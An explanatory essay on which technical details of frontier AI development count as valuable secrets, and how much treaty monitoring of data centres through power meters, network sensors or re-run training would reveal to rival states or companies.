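# Which details of AI development are valuable secrets, and what treaty monitoring would expose

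## What is there to keep secret in the making of an AI model?

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these numbers by training the model on trillions of words. The model predicts a stretch of text, and the training software measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The parameters' final values are the model's weights. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability yet reached. Making one takes thousands of specialised chips running for months.

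Several groups of researchers have proposed that states agree on rules for AI development. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit their own work unless they can check that others do the same, since a state that holds back alone could end up weaker. Checking might involve power meters and network sensors in the data centres where developers train models. The host state, where the data centre stands, may object that the readings would reveal secrets. The strength of that objection depends on what secrets there are, so it helps to follow one model from plan to release.

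### From plan to release

Most developers disclose little about how they make their models. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence disclosed nearly everything. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models, which the team released with their training data, code, logs and intermediate versions. The largest has 379 billion parameters and uses about 24 billion of them for each token (a word or a piece of one). It ranks with the better open-weight models of its time (models whose weights anyone can download), which puts it just short of the frontier.

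A full-size training run costs too much to repeat, so the team made its main choices by testing small models. One of these choices was the batch size, the amount of text the model processes between two adjustments of its parameters. The team began with a target close to the 63 million tokens that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had used for an earlier model. It then tested scaled-down versions on three small models and found that halving the batch size cut the training error by 3 to 5 percent. On text that the models had not trained on, the gain was about 1 percent at best, and in one case it disappeared. Based on these results, the team halved its target to 34 million tokens. A rival who learned only the final number could skip those experiments, and probably nobody outside the research group knew that number before publication.

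For training data, the team gathered web text, code, mathematics and scientific papers, and added about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, text that other models had generated or rewritten. It chose the proportions by predicting how a full-size model would score on standard tests, because results from small models pointed to a different mix. Much of the raw text is on the open web, but the team says the procedures for filtering, rewriting and weighting it are the part of model development that open releases "most rarely disclose". The two chapters on data fill about half of the team's report.

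Pretraining is the first and general stage, in which the model learns to predict all this material. The big model went through 15.1 trillion tokens in 450,000 steps, on servers that each held eight Nvidia H200 chips. With the active parameter count and the token count in hand, anyone can estimate the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into the run. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token:

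6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The error jumped every so often during the run, and on forty occasions the team rewound training past the latest saved copy to an older one. Near step 199,555, the error rose from about 0.9 to about 18. Training resumed from step 199,500 and failed again in almost the same place in five of the six attempts that got that far. Going back to step 196,000 fixed the problem, but it returned a few hundred steps later. Near step 200,520, the run restarted from one saved copy more than forty times and got through only after the team rewound further. An engineer who has dealt with such failures knows something useful about how far to rewind and when to stop trying. At most companies, that knowledge would reach outsiders only through the engineer.

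Where a separate company operates the data centre, it usually knows the size and duration of a developer's big training runs. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), cloud companies already count the chip-hours each customer uses, because they bill for them, and some also collect figures on power draw and network bandwidth. The operator need not know what the customer's training data looks like.

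After pretraining, the team trained the model on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material and extended the length of text it can handle at once from about 8,000 tokens to about 500,000. Many developers now have an intermediate stage like this. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), technical reports outline this stage but rarely explain how its data "is constructed, filtered, and weighted".

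Post-training turns the result into something capable and usable. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to make five versions of the model, with specialities including search, tool use and scientific reasoning. In this method, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the outcomes, and training favours whatever scored well. The team then merged the five sets of weights into one, which took minutes, and trained the merged model on worked demonstrations aimed at its remaining gaps. The whole process took about 13 days. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, describes a similar plan, except that the specialists are combined by distillation, in which a single student model is trained to match them. These outlines can be explained in a short conversation, but the tasks, the scoring rules and the order of the steps take much longer to explain and require a good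 deal of the work.

Companies differ in how many of their employees know such things. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a pair of coding models, describes how someone outside the core post-training team ran the early post-training stages of the smaller model. They could do this because the whole company shares its tools and keeps a full history of every training run, so any researcher can repeat and adapt one. This openness also means that one dishonest or careless employee could give away a great deal.

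Finally, the developer compresses the weights, speeds up the software that runs them, tests the model for safety and copies it to the servers that handle users' requests. From then on, outsiders can study the model's answers, speed and price.

### Three groups of details

The details of making an AI model fall into three groups. The first is facts about resources: the parameter count, the training compute, the dates of the training run and the cluster layout. The layout covers where the cluster is, how many chips it has and how the operator powers, cools and connects them. The second group is know-how, which includes data selection, post-training methods and the training recipe, which is the full set of choices that produces a model, down to the fixes for failures. The third group is the weights.

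Know-how is close to what *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, calls algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The term excludes raw datasets but includes methods of cleaning and curating data, and the same distinction works here. The reasons for keeping one web page and discarding another may be valuable secrets, even though the pages themselves generally are not.

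These categories overlap a little, but they are distinct enough to be useful. The K2 weights fill a file of 758 gigabytes, two bytes for each of 379 billion parameters, so anyone who learns the file size can work out the parameter count. Weights also reveal some of the techniques used to produce them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. The batch size is a quantity, but the developers chose it by running a set of experiments.

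The distinction matters mostly because the groups need different protection. Weights are a file, so a developer can keep them on a few secured servers, limit who has access and monitor outgoing traffic. Copying 758 gigabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about an hour and forty minutes, which gives an alert security team some chance of noticing. This protection has weak points, since every machine that runs the model needs the weights in some form, but at least everyone agrees on what to protect.

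Know-how, by contrast, is spread across the code on developers' machines, the design documents and chat messages that record the reasoning behind it, and people's memories. One training recipe can exist in all of these forms, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief can target each differently, by copying the code, stealing the document or drawing the developer into conversation. Some of the most valuable ideas are also very small. Participants in the RAND workshop thought that an idea like the attention mechanism, the core of nearly all current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. The RAND researchers' main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means letting as few people as possible know the whole. The Laguna developer works in roughly the opposite way, and the RAND researchers concede that strict compartmentalisation would hinder ordinary research.

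Someone who steals a model's weights can run that model the same day. Stealing the recipe gives the thief nothing to run at first, but with enough chips, data and engineers, they can use it to build the model and its successors. Which theft is worse depends on the thief and on properties of the secret, such as how long it stays useful.

### What a monitor would collect

Treaty monitoring of AI exists so far only as proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Seven would send inspectors into data centres, four would use measuring devices outside the chips, and three would have someone re-run part of the declared work to check whether the results match. Baker and colleagues call the party under inspection the Prover and the party that inspects the Verifier. The Prover declares its large clusters and their uses, and the Verifier looks for anything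 inconsistent with that declaration. The Verifier could be an international body or a rival government, as when the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's nuclear arms, so the host state would naturally worry about what an inspection might reveal.

How much monitoring could expose depends heavily on its type. Some instruments collect only telemetry, which means readings from outside the computation such as power draw, temperature, or the volume and timing of network traffic. The simplest example is a power meter on the cable that feeds a building. Its readings contain no text, code or weights, but they can still be informative, as *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) explains. During training, the chips alternate between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. This cycle repeats about once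 a second and produces a faint rhythm in the power draw of the whole facility. In simulated data, two meter readings a second were enough to detect the rhythm. Other work with a similar cycle can also trigger the method, because it detects a regular schedule.

Other proposals would capture records of the computation itself. A network tap, a device that copies what passes along a cable, can log a sample of the data that chips send one another, which in training includes the numbers the model is computing with. Re-running declared work requires even more information, because whoever repeats a stretch of training needs the code, the data and a saved copy of the weights. Baker and colleagues accept that declarations of how a developer used its chips would contain its core intellectual property, but declarations of which chips it owns would be less directly useful to a competitor. This distinction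 roughly matches the one between know-how and weights on one side and resources on the other.

A record can be captured without being shown to the Verifier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes re-running declared work only in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that turns all traffic in and out of a data centre into hashes, short fingerprints that do not reveal the content behind them. The Verifier receives only the hashes, while the Prover keeps the originals and must produce some of them on request. A secure facility then checks these and reports back without showing the material to the Verifier. Nobody has yet run such a system between hostile states, so a host state would be taking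 a risk on engineering that exists only on paper.

The term "network sensor" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean a device that counts the bytes on a cable, which collects telemetry, or one that copies them, which captures records. The two may look much alike to a worried official. Baker and colleagues add that a monitoring device could conceal espionage functions unless both sides inspect its design and manufacture, so even a power meter needs vetting.

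Revealing a chip count is a different sort of loss from revealing a training recipe, and either loss depends on what a rival already knows. The host state's objection to monitoring, in its simplest form, overlooks both points. It is that any instrument good enough to show that the state keeps the agreement is also good enough to show a rival how it builds its models. Baker and colleagues report that in past agreements it has been politically crucial that inspection not expose secrets that matter to national security, and somewhat less important that it not expose trade secrets.

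The quantity to estimate is what a rival would learn from monitoring that it could not already learn by other means. For the K2 models, this added leakage would be close to zero because the team published everything, though a rival would learn some things a few months early. For a secretive company, it could be large or small, depending on which details already get out through publications, departing staff, suppliers and spies, and on whether the monitors only read a meter or copy the network traffic.

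## What makes a technical secret valuable to a rival?

The amount a developer spent discovering a secret is a poor guide to what a rival would gain from it, because the rival may already know it, lack the means to use it, or be building something that doesn't need it. In a study for RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list six properties of an algorithmic insight. Transferability and shelf life affect how much an adversary would want it, while size, access, medium and observability affect how hard it is to protect.

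### Six properties of a secret

A secret's size is the amount of information it contains, and smaller secrets are harder to keep, other things being equal. The K2 Team's batch size was a single number that anyone could remember after hearing it once, whereas a complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code.

Access is the number of people who need the secret to do their jobs. The engineers who run the servers have to know the method for compressing a model's weights, while a small research team can keep an untested idea about architecture to itself.

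A secret's medium is where it is recorded. A planned architecture change, for example, may be in both the source code and a slide for executives.

Observability is how much outsiders can infer about a technique from the product. The RAND researchers give the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Competitors could see that idea as soon as the models went on sale. But a trick that makes training more stable may leave no trace in the finished model.

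A transferable secret works across many models, tasks or kinds of hardware. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. A rival who stole that method before it was published could have improved every language model they trained afterwards. By contrast, the K2 Team's discovery that it had to go back to step 196,000 to get past one failure applies only to that training run.

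A secret's shelf life is how long it stays useful. It can end because someone else makes the same discovery or because the field moves on. For example, a setting tuned for one generation of chips loses its value as developers replace those chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

The RAND researchers see no strong correlation between how valuable a secret is and how easy it is to defend. This is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, based on examples and the views of workshop participants. In their summary, they go a little further and say that some of the qualities that make an insight valuable, such as being compact and widely applicable, also make it hard to secure. In either case, the effort spent guarding a fact is weak evidence of its value, so a host state cannot show that its data centre's power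 readings are valuable by pointing to the security around the building.

The value of a stolen recipe also depends on whether the thief has the compute, data and talent to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow for some exceptions, since a thief without these could sell the recipe to someone who has them, or use part of it to close a particular gap. Some kinds of know-how also take fewer resources to use than others. Pretraining a frontier model takes thousands of chips, but a small team can apply many post-training methods to a model that anyone can download.

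RAND does not rank particular insights. It declines to estimate the damage from any one theft and leaves each organisation to decide which of its insights are sensitive. A claim that a data-filtering method is worth more or less to a rival than a chip count therefore needs its own argument.

### Know-how that went out of date

A recent lawsuit in Texas shows how a secret can lose its value without leaking. TuSimple, a self-driving truck developer, closed its American operations in 2023. It later renamed itself CreateAI and moved into animation and video games. Meanwhile, its co-founder and former chief executive, Xiaodi Hou, started a new self-driving truck company, Bot Auto. CreateAI accused Bot Auto of using its trade secrets and asked for a temporary injunction. The trial court refused, and the Fifteenth Court of Appeals upheld the refusal in September 2026, according to the legal blog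 600 Commerce.

One of the claimed secrets was a system for labelling road images. TuSimple's trucks relied on convolutional neural networks, an older kind of image-recognition model. According to Bot Auto's *Brief of Appellee* (2025), workers had to draw a rectangle around each car or person in huge numbers of pictures to train the networks to recognise them. Cameras and laser sensors needed separate networks, so the company had to repeat the work for each. Bot Auto used a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer can learn largely without labels, by predicting hidden images in a sequence, and a single network could handle all the sensors.

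*What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?*, by the lawyer Brown (2026), explains how this difference affected the ruling. TuSimple and Bot Auto both sorted some things into "red" and "green" classes, but the court did not accept this overlap as proof that Bot Auto had taken the much larger labelling system. The evidence also supported the conclusion that the old labelling rules were of little use to the new design. Hou testified that even a copy of TuSimple's entire source code would be useless to Bot Auto.

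Hou had an obvious interest in saying so, and CreateAI argued that Bot Auto could not have progressed so quickly without CreateAI's secrets. The ruling is also narrow. The appeal court decided only whether the trial judge had abused her discretion on preliminary evidence, and Brown notes that it relied on other grounds, including doubts about whether the information was secret at all. CreateAI claimed the arrangement of sensors on its trucks as a secret, but the court remarked that such sensors could be "no more secret than side-view mirrors", and CreateAI had already shown the arrangement to investors in a presentation.

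A technical secret's value to a rival depends on how much work the rival would need to do today to get the same result, however much work the owner put in. TuSimple had 100 to 200 employees working for more than a year on its software infrastructure, which is at least 100 person-years of work. Bot Auto says that eight people built its equivalent in four months using free open-source tools, which is less than three person-years. If those figures are roughly right, a thief who took TuSimple's infrastructure in 2023 would have saved at most three person-years of work.

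The same lawsuit also shows that using a secret takes more than money and talent. Hou had led the team that built the original system, so hardly anyone was better placed to exploit the labelling rules, but they did not fit what he was building. Likewise, if a treaty inspector passed on how a developer labels its data, a rival's engineers might understand it perfectly but have no use for it.

### Copying, assessment and attack

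So far, the rival has been someone who wants to build the same thing. A government can also use secrets to assess how strong another state is, or to plan sabotage or a military strike. A fact that is valuable for copying, assessment or attack may be almost useless for the other two.

The route of a data centre's cooling pipes would help a saboteur but would not help anyone train a model. The training compute of a recent run would help a foreign ministry estimate how capable the resulting model is. It would be much less useful to an engineer trying to build a similar model, who would still need the training recipe, and useless to a saboteur. A good rule for discarding low-quality web pages is valuable almost entirely because a rival can copy it. The rival could apply the rule to its own data within days, but would learn little from it about the strength of the developer's next model.

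Some secrets are valuable in more than one way. A list of the websites a developer uses for training data could help a rival collect the same text, and could also show a saboteur where to plant misleading text. Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model, measure its abilities and search it for weaknesses.

How long a secret stays valuable also depends on how a rival would use it. Suppose a rival learns that a large training run will last from March to June. A saboteur who wants to interrupt the run has no use for this information by July, but an analyst who wants to know when a stronger model will appear can use it until the developer releases the model. Holding back the meter readings for six months would therefore remove most of the danger of attack on that run. The same delay would do much less to protect a training method that stays useful for two years.

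An official who calls a reading "sensitive" could have any of these uses in mind, and each calls for a different remedy. A state worried about attack might ask inspectors to keep the building's layout confidential. A state worried about copying would care more about who can see the code and the network traffic. Assessment is harder to guard against because some of it is the purpose of an inspection. The Verifier has to learn enough about the other side's activities to judge whether they stay within the agreed limits.

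### When states choose to show their strength

States do not always want to prevent rivals from assessing their capabilities. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* examines how states handle secret military capabilities during long peacetime competition. A state that reveals one may gain political influence, but it also gives its adversary a chance to prepare countermeasures. If the state stays silent, its adversaries remain, in the paper's words, "unaware of, and unimpressed by, the real balance of power".

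Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it could be duplicated and when they doubt that the adversary can counter it. The first condition makes sense if a state risks less by exposing something it can replace. The second helps distinguish kinds of AI secret. A state that finds an unknown flaw in a rival's software has good reason to say nothing, because the rival could repair the flaw. A cluster of 100,000 chips computes just as fast after a rival has counted them, even if the rival responds by buying more.

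This suggests that a state with a large cluster often has little reason to hide its size and may even want to advertise it. But if a state has fewer chips than its rivals suppose, an accurate count would expose its weakness. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* also describes how a state can reveal part of a capability so that competitors waste money on defences against something they do not fully understand. Inspectors' measurements would make that kind of bluff harder. A state may therefore have a real strategic reason to object to the measurements, even if they would not help anyone build a model.

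Green and Long write about military capabilities, but most AI secrets belong to companies, which have customers and investors to impress as well as adversaries to deter. Their trade-off between influence and countermeasures also may not fully account for technological diffusion, the spread of the technology behind a capability to others. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate this risk in *Correspondence*. A display that a state intends only for assessment could still help copyists, even if it reveals only that a certain approach works.

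### Where the Smyth Report drew the line

The United States built the atomic bomb in secret through the Manhattan Project, but once it used the bomb in 1945, it could no longer hide that the project existed or had succeeded. According to *Security Classification of Information*, the bombing of Hiroshima was in effect the first declassification of atomic information. The bombing of Nagasaki was the second, because it revealed that a bomb could use plutonium. The third was the *Smyth Report* (1945), a public account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth.

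General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, asked for rules on what the account could include, and his scientific adviser Richard Tolman wrote them. The criteria included whether competent scientists already knew a fact, whether they could guess it from existing knowledge once they knew the project had succeeded, and whether a group of about fifteen scientists could discover it for themselves. These criteria concern how much a reader would gain from the fact, so the amount the project had spent discovering it did not settle whether it could be published.

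In his foreword, Groves wrote that security still prevented a full account, but that the public could have the project's administrative history and the basic science behind it. That distinction is fairly close to the one between resources and know-how, although basic science is also knowledge. The precedent is imperfect for AI monitoring because the government was choosing what to publish about its own finished project, whereas a host state would be letting others measure work in progress.

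The officials responsible for secrecy supported publication. Smyth explained years later that they thought complete secrecy was impossible because so many people had taken part and the discoveries were so spectacular. They expected an extensive official account to set a limit that they could use to prevent further unofficial releases. OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, from the US Department of Energy, similarly explains that releasing selected information would make it easier to protect the most secret parts.

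Smyth believed that events had proved the officials right. But he was judging his own report, and Soviet spies had passed on details of the bomb's design before it appeared, so the history is a weak test of whether they were right. The officials' reasoning is still useful. When a secrecy rule covers facts that thousands of people know, breaches become routine, and it gets harder to tell a serious leak from a trivial one. A host state that treats its chip count and its training recipe as equally secret may have the same problem.

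### A rough measure of added leakage

These considerations can go into a simple expression for the added leakage from a single fact:

added leakage = saving × chance that the rival does not already know × ability to use the fact

The saving is the time or compute that the rival would need today to find out the same thing itself. The chance that the rival does not already know the fact and its ability to use it each run from 0 to 1. An ability of 1 means that it could realise the whole saving. If any of the three terms is zero, the added leakage is zero. In the Texas lawsuit, the sensor layout failed on the second term, the chance that the fact was not already known, because investors had already seen it. According to Hou, the labelling rules failed on the third, the ability to use the fact.

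The expression measures how valuable a secret is for copying. It would give the route of a cooling pipe a score of zero because knowing the route doesn't help an engineer copy the technology, though it could be very useful to a saboteur. Value for assessment and attack has to be judged separately, based on what the rival might do with the information.

Two invented cases show how the expression works. All the numbers are made up.

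In the first invented case, a power meter shows that a developer's latest training run lasted 90 days. This would save a rival developer 10 days of planning for its own run. There is an even chance that the rival already knows the duration from other sources, and it could realise 90 percent of the saving:

10 days × 0.5 × 0.9 = 4.5 days

In the second invented case, a fault in a device that copies network traffic exposes a complete post-training recipe. The rival would need 200 days to work out something equally good. There is an 80 percent chance that it does not already have the recipe, and it has enough chips and skilled staff to realise 60 percent of the saving:

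200 days × 0.8 × 0.6 = 96 days

The gain depends heavily on which rival learns the recipe. A country with few chips might have an ability of only 0.05, which reduces the gain to 8 days. A leading developer might have an ability of 0.95, but it is also more likely to have found a similar recipe already. If the chance that it has not is 0.2, it gains 38 days. In this example, a rival somewhat behind the leaders gains the most, because it can use the recipe but has not yet discovered it. A host state's claim that monitoring would help "competitors" is therefore hard to evaluate until the state says which ones.

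Both calculations assume that the rival learns the fact. The power meter in the first case reports the run's duration in normal operation, but the recipe in the second case leaks only if something goes wrong. If the chance of that is 5 percent, the rival's expected gain from the recipe falls from 96 days to 4.8, almost the same as from the meter. The host state might still object more strongly to the device that copies traffic, because it cannot take back a leaked recipe and might reasonably prefer a small, certain loss to a small chance of a large one.

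## What would a rival gain from knowing a model's size and training schedule?

A rival who saw readings from a power meter on a data centre's supply cable could tell when a large training run started, paused and ended. When the run starts, thousands of chips go from nearly idle to nearly full power, and the building's power draw rises by tens of megawatts. The draw falls when the run pauses or ends. Even hourly readings would show these changes if one run took up most of the building.

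An analyst who knew the type of chip could also use the size of the jump to make a rough count of the busy chips. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), a paper on protecting power grids, lists the typical power draw of the Nvidia H100, a common training chip, as about 100 watts when idle and up to 700 when working. After accounting for losses in the power supply, each chip that starts work adds 667 watts to the load on the grid, so 100,000 chips add 66.7 megawatts. The count would be somewhat off, because cooling and other equipment also use more power when the chips are busy.

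### What the readings show during a run

Much of the published work on the power draw of training clusters comes from engineers who want to keep it steady. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for smoothing power draw, large clusters may lose 80 to 95 percent of their load in a fraction of a second. These drops happen every few seconds, at the end of each training step, and also every few minutes, less predictably, when the run saves a copy of the model, restarts or hits a fault.

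Someone with a meter on the K2 Team's building could therefore probably have seen many of the restarts described earlier. They would have learned roughly when the run was in trouble, but not how far back the team had to go to get past a failure, which is the detail another engineer could use.

Faster readings help to tell training from other work. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide anything, Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms 1 percent of the time. Training produces a steady rhythm, while serving users does not, because the mix of requests changes at every step. Averaging each reading over a full second weakens this signal about a hundredfold, so an ordinary billing meter would probably miss it. The researchers have not yet tested the method on a real data centre.

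Engineers see these power swings at real clusters. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) explains that when one pretraining run takes up most of a cluster, the swings can endanger the grid or damage equipment. The engineers tried software that evens out the load, and the swings disappeared on a very large training cluster. Operators who use such software only to protect the grid and their equipment could unintentionally hide the swings from a monitor, although the building's power draw would still rise when a run starts and fall when it ends.

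Readings from a single building may also mislead, because developers sometimes spread one run over several sites. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes how each site then shows the same rhythm in the readings that grid operators routinely collect. An outsider with access to those readings could tell that distant buildings were working on one model. A single campus can also host many runs. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) describes campuses filling up with near-identical jobs, including large numbers of small ones that adapt existing models, so a campus's power draw need not reflect a single model.

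Counting the bytes on network cables reveals a little more. Training can require an enormous flow of data between a cluster's pods, which are groups of server racks. Answering users takes far less. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, puts the traffic in and out of a pod that serves users at only a few gigabits per second. However, operators often split the work of answering users between two pods that exchange a lot of data, so heavy traffic between pods does not prove that a model is being trained.

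None of these readings contain the training data, the objective (what the training rewards) or the code. Such secrets would also be hard to infer from a facility's total power, because it combines the work of thousands of chips, and very different workloads can produce the same total. File size is a weaker argument. Two power readings a second for 90 days come to about 15.6 million numbers, or 31 megabytes at two bytes each. The K2 weights take up about 24,000 times as much space, but a smaller secret would fit.

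That argument weakens as the sensor gets closer to the chips. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) mentions experiments in which physical emissions from a single chip revealed a model's architecture. A host state would therefore have good reason to accept a meter on the building's power supply but refuse one on the circuit board.

### From chips and days to training compute

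Suppose that a rival knows a cluster has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that a run lasted 90 days. That is roughly the peak speed of an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so they achieve only a fraction of the peak. This fraction is the utilisation, and 30 to 50 percent is a reasonable range for a large run. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds:

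100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This estimate is less precise than it looks because it depends on several things the meter doesn't measure. One is the number format, which is how many digits the chip keeps in each calculation. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers. Nvidia's older A100 chip has a peak of 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit ones. If the developer in the example had trained in an 8-bit format at double the speed, the upper figure would be 7.8 × 10²⁶.

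A data center's total energy use may give only a rough estimate of the operations performed. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, thought the estimate could be reasonable, though perhaps only good enough to catch large violations. Kimpson and colleagues later measured A100 chips and found that the energy per operation varies with the number format, the values in the calculation and the chip's settings, which makes the estimate less reliable. Baker and colleagues would reduce the error by measuring each chip, but that might mean altering the servers to fit thousands of extra sensors, whereas a few standard meters can cover a building.

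The chips also do work that adds nothing to the finished model. They often discard intermediate results to save memory, then recalculate them later. Scher and Thiergart describe a run declared at 10²⁵ operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Failed stretches of training also use as much power as successful ones. If the 30 percent utilisation in the earlier example counted every operation, including a similar share of repeated ones, and the developer discarded a fifth of the run, only about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations would have gone into the model. The plausible range would then be 1.2 to 7.8 × 10²⁶, a factor of more than six.

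The cluster may also have trained more than one model. At 40 percent utilisation, it performs 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, so it could have completed three consecutive runs of that size in the same 90 days. A meter would probably show the breaks between runs, but it would not show whether a break separated two models or two attempts at the same one.

### Why the compute does not give the size

The rule of thumb from the K2 example connects compute to size:

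C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

At 40 percent utilisation, the example run comes to 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. That is enough to train a model with one trillion parameters on about 52 trillion tokens, or one with half a trillion parameters on about 104 trillion tokens. The meter readings fit both equally well, along with any other combination of parameters and tokens that has the same product.

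A rival could narrow this down by guessing how many tokens the developer used per parameter. At 60 tokens per parameter, the run would produce a model with about 930 billion parameters. But this ratio varies a lot between developers. The largest K2 model was pretrained on about 640 tokens per active parameter, and at that ratio the same run would produce a model with only 285 billion. A developer might train a smaller model for longer because it is cheaper to run once customers start using it.

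The rhythm of the power draw gives the rival another equation but adds another unknown, the batch size. Suppose each training step takes 10 seconds. The cluster then performs about 4 × 10²⁰ operations per step, which must equal six times the parameter count times the batch size in tokens. With one trillion parameters, the batch would be 67 million tokens, and with half a trillion it would be 133 million. A rival who had a good idea of the model's size from elsewhere could therefore get a rough batch size. The estimate would have to be quite accurate to be useful, because the K2 Team's experiments were about whether to halve the batch, and the errors in the compute estimate are already larger than a factor of two.

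Sparse models weaken the connection further. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, so N in the formula counts only the parameters active for a given token. The largest K2 model has 16 times as many total parameters as active ones. Even a rival who established that a model had one trillion active parameters would not know whether it had one trillion or 16 trillion in total.

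The formula does not hold for reinforcement learning. The model spends much of this stage producing attempts at tasks, which takes about two operations per active parameter per token instead of six, and the developer may discard many of the attempts. Power draw during those periods is probably closer to that of serving users than to that of pretraining. As developers move more of their compute into this stage, the total compute for a run reveals less about the model's size.

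### What the schedule and the compute are worth

Knowing a model's size and training schedule would mainly help a rival assess what the developer is doing. The end of a long training run suggests that a new model is coming, and a competitor who knew this could release its own model sooner or offer customers a discount to sign before the launch.

The delay between the end of pretraining and the release varies, which limits the value of the schedule. Post-training took the K2 Team about 13 days, but a company with more products and more safety testing might take months. Some runs may not lead to a new model at all. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of training runs on the forum LessWrong, thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, both continue pretraining their existing models (reply to backslashN, 2026, in *backslashN's Shortform*). If so, a company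 can release an intermediate version at almost any time, and the building's power draw may not change much when it does.

If a saboteur interrupts a training run that saves its work regularly, the developer loses only the time since the last saved copy and the time repairs take. The schedule is much more useful to someone who can do lasting damage to the building, and doing such damage depends on knowing the site.

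Spending is easier to estimate than timing or size. A run on 100,000 chips for 90 days uses 216 million chip-hours, which would cost $432 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. An investor or a finance ministry might care about that number, but it covers only the chips in one building, and outsiders already estimate developers' total compute. The research group Epoch AI thinks the best-funded frontier developers together probably have less than half of the world's AI compute.

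The most valuable thing a rival could learn is probably how efficient the developer's training methods are. If two models perform equally well and one was trained with a third of the compute, its developer's methods are about three times as efficient, at least for that kind of task. The public can test both models after release, so the rival only needs to find out how much compute was used. It would then know that better methods exist and roughly how much compute they save. It wouldn't know what the methods are, but it might look harder for them or try harder to steal them.

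### What the numbers are worth for copying

Knowing the parameter count saves little work for a rival building a similar model, because a competent laboratory can find a good size itself. It trains several sets of small models, giving each model in a set the same amount of compute but a different size. In every set, one size gives the lowest error. The laboratory plots these best sizes against compute and extends the line to the amount of compute planned for the full run. The K2 Team used small models in much the same way to choose its batch size.

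Developers run experiments like these routinely. An Anthropic researcher interviewed in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* says the useful results go to the people who decide on the big training runs, to reduce their uncertainty before they commit the compute. A rival would have to do most of this work anyway. The best size depends on the data, the architecture and how the developer plans to sell the model, so a size that suits one company may be wrong for another.

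But small experiments can miss valuable improvements. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little in small models and much more in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A laboratory that tested it only at the smaller scale might drop it. That laboratory would benefit from learning that a leading developer had committed a huge training run to the design.

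But that is a fact about architecture, which a power meter would not reveal. The rival would know that someone had used 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but would have to find out the rest from the released model, a former employee or its own large experiments. The blind spot therefore makes some know-how more valuable but adds little to the value of the telemetry.

### How good the outside estimates are

People who think monitoring is harmless sometimes argue that rivals already know these numbers. Outsiders can estimate them. Each token a model generates takes about two operations per active parameter, and the chip also has to read those parameters from memory, so a model's price and speed both give clues to its size. To estimate size from price, an outsider subtracts a guessed profit margin and calculates how large a model the company could run for the remaining money.

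In December 2026, an article by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offered an unusual chance to check such estimates. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses how developers could pace their progress and includes Anthropic's loss curve, a record of its models' prediction error over time. According to the article, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates had typically been too high.

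Nesov's figures show how far off a careful estimate could be. Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models began with a pretraining run of about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in an 8-bit format and had about 650 billion active parameters. After Anthropic's statement, Nesov instead assumed that the company trained in a 16-bit format, trained on half as many tokens per parameter, and used its chips less efficiently to serve customers. Lower efficiency makes each parameter more expensive to run, so the same price implies a smaller model.

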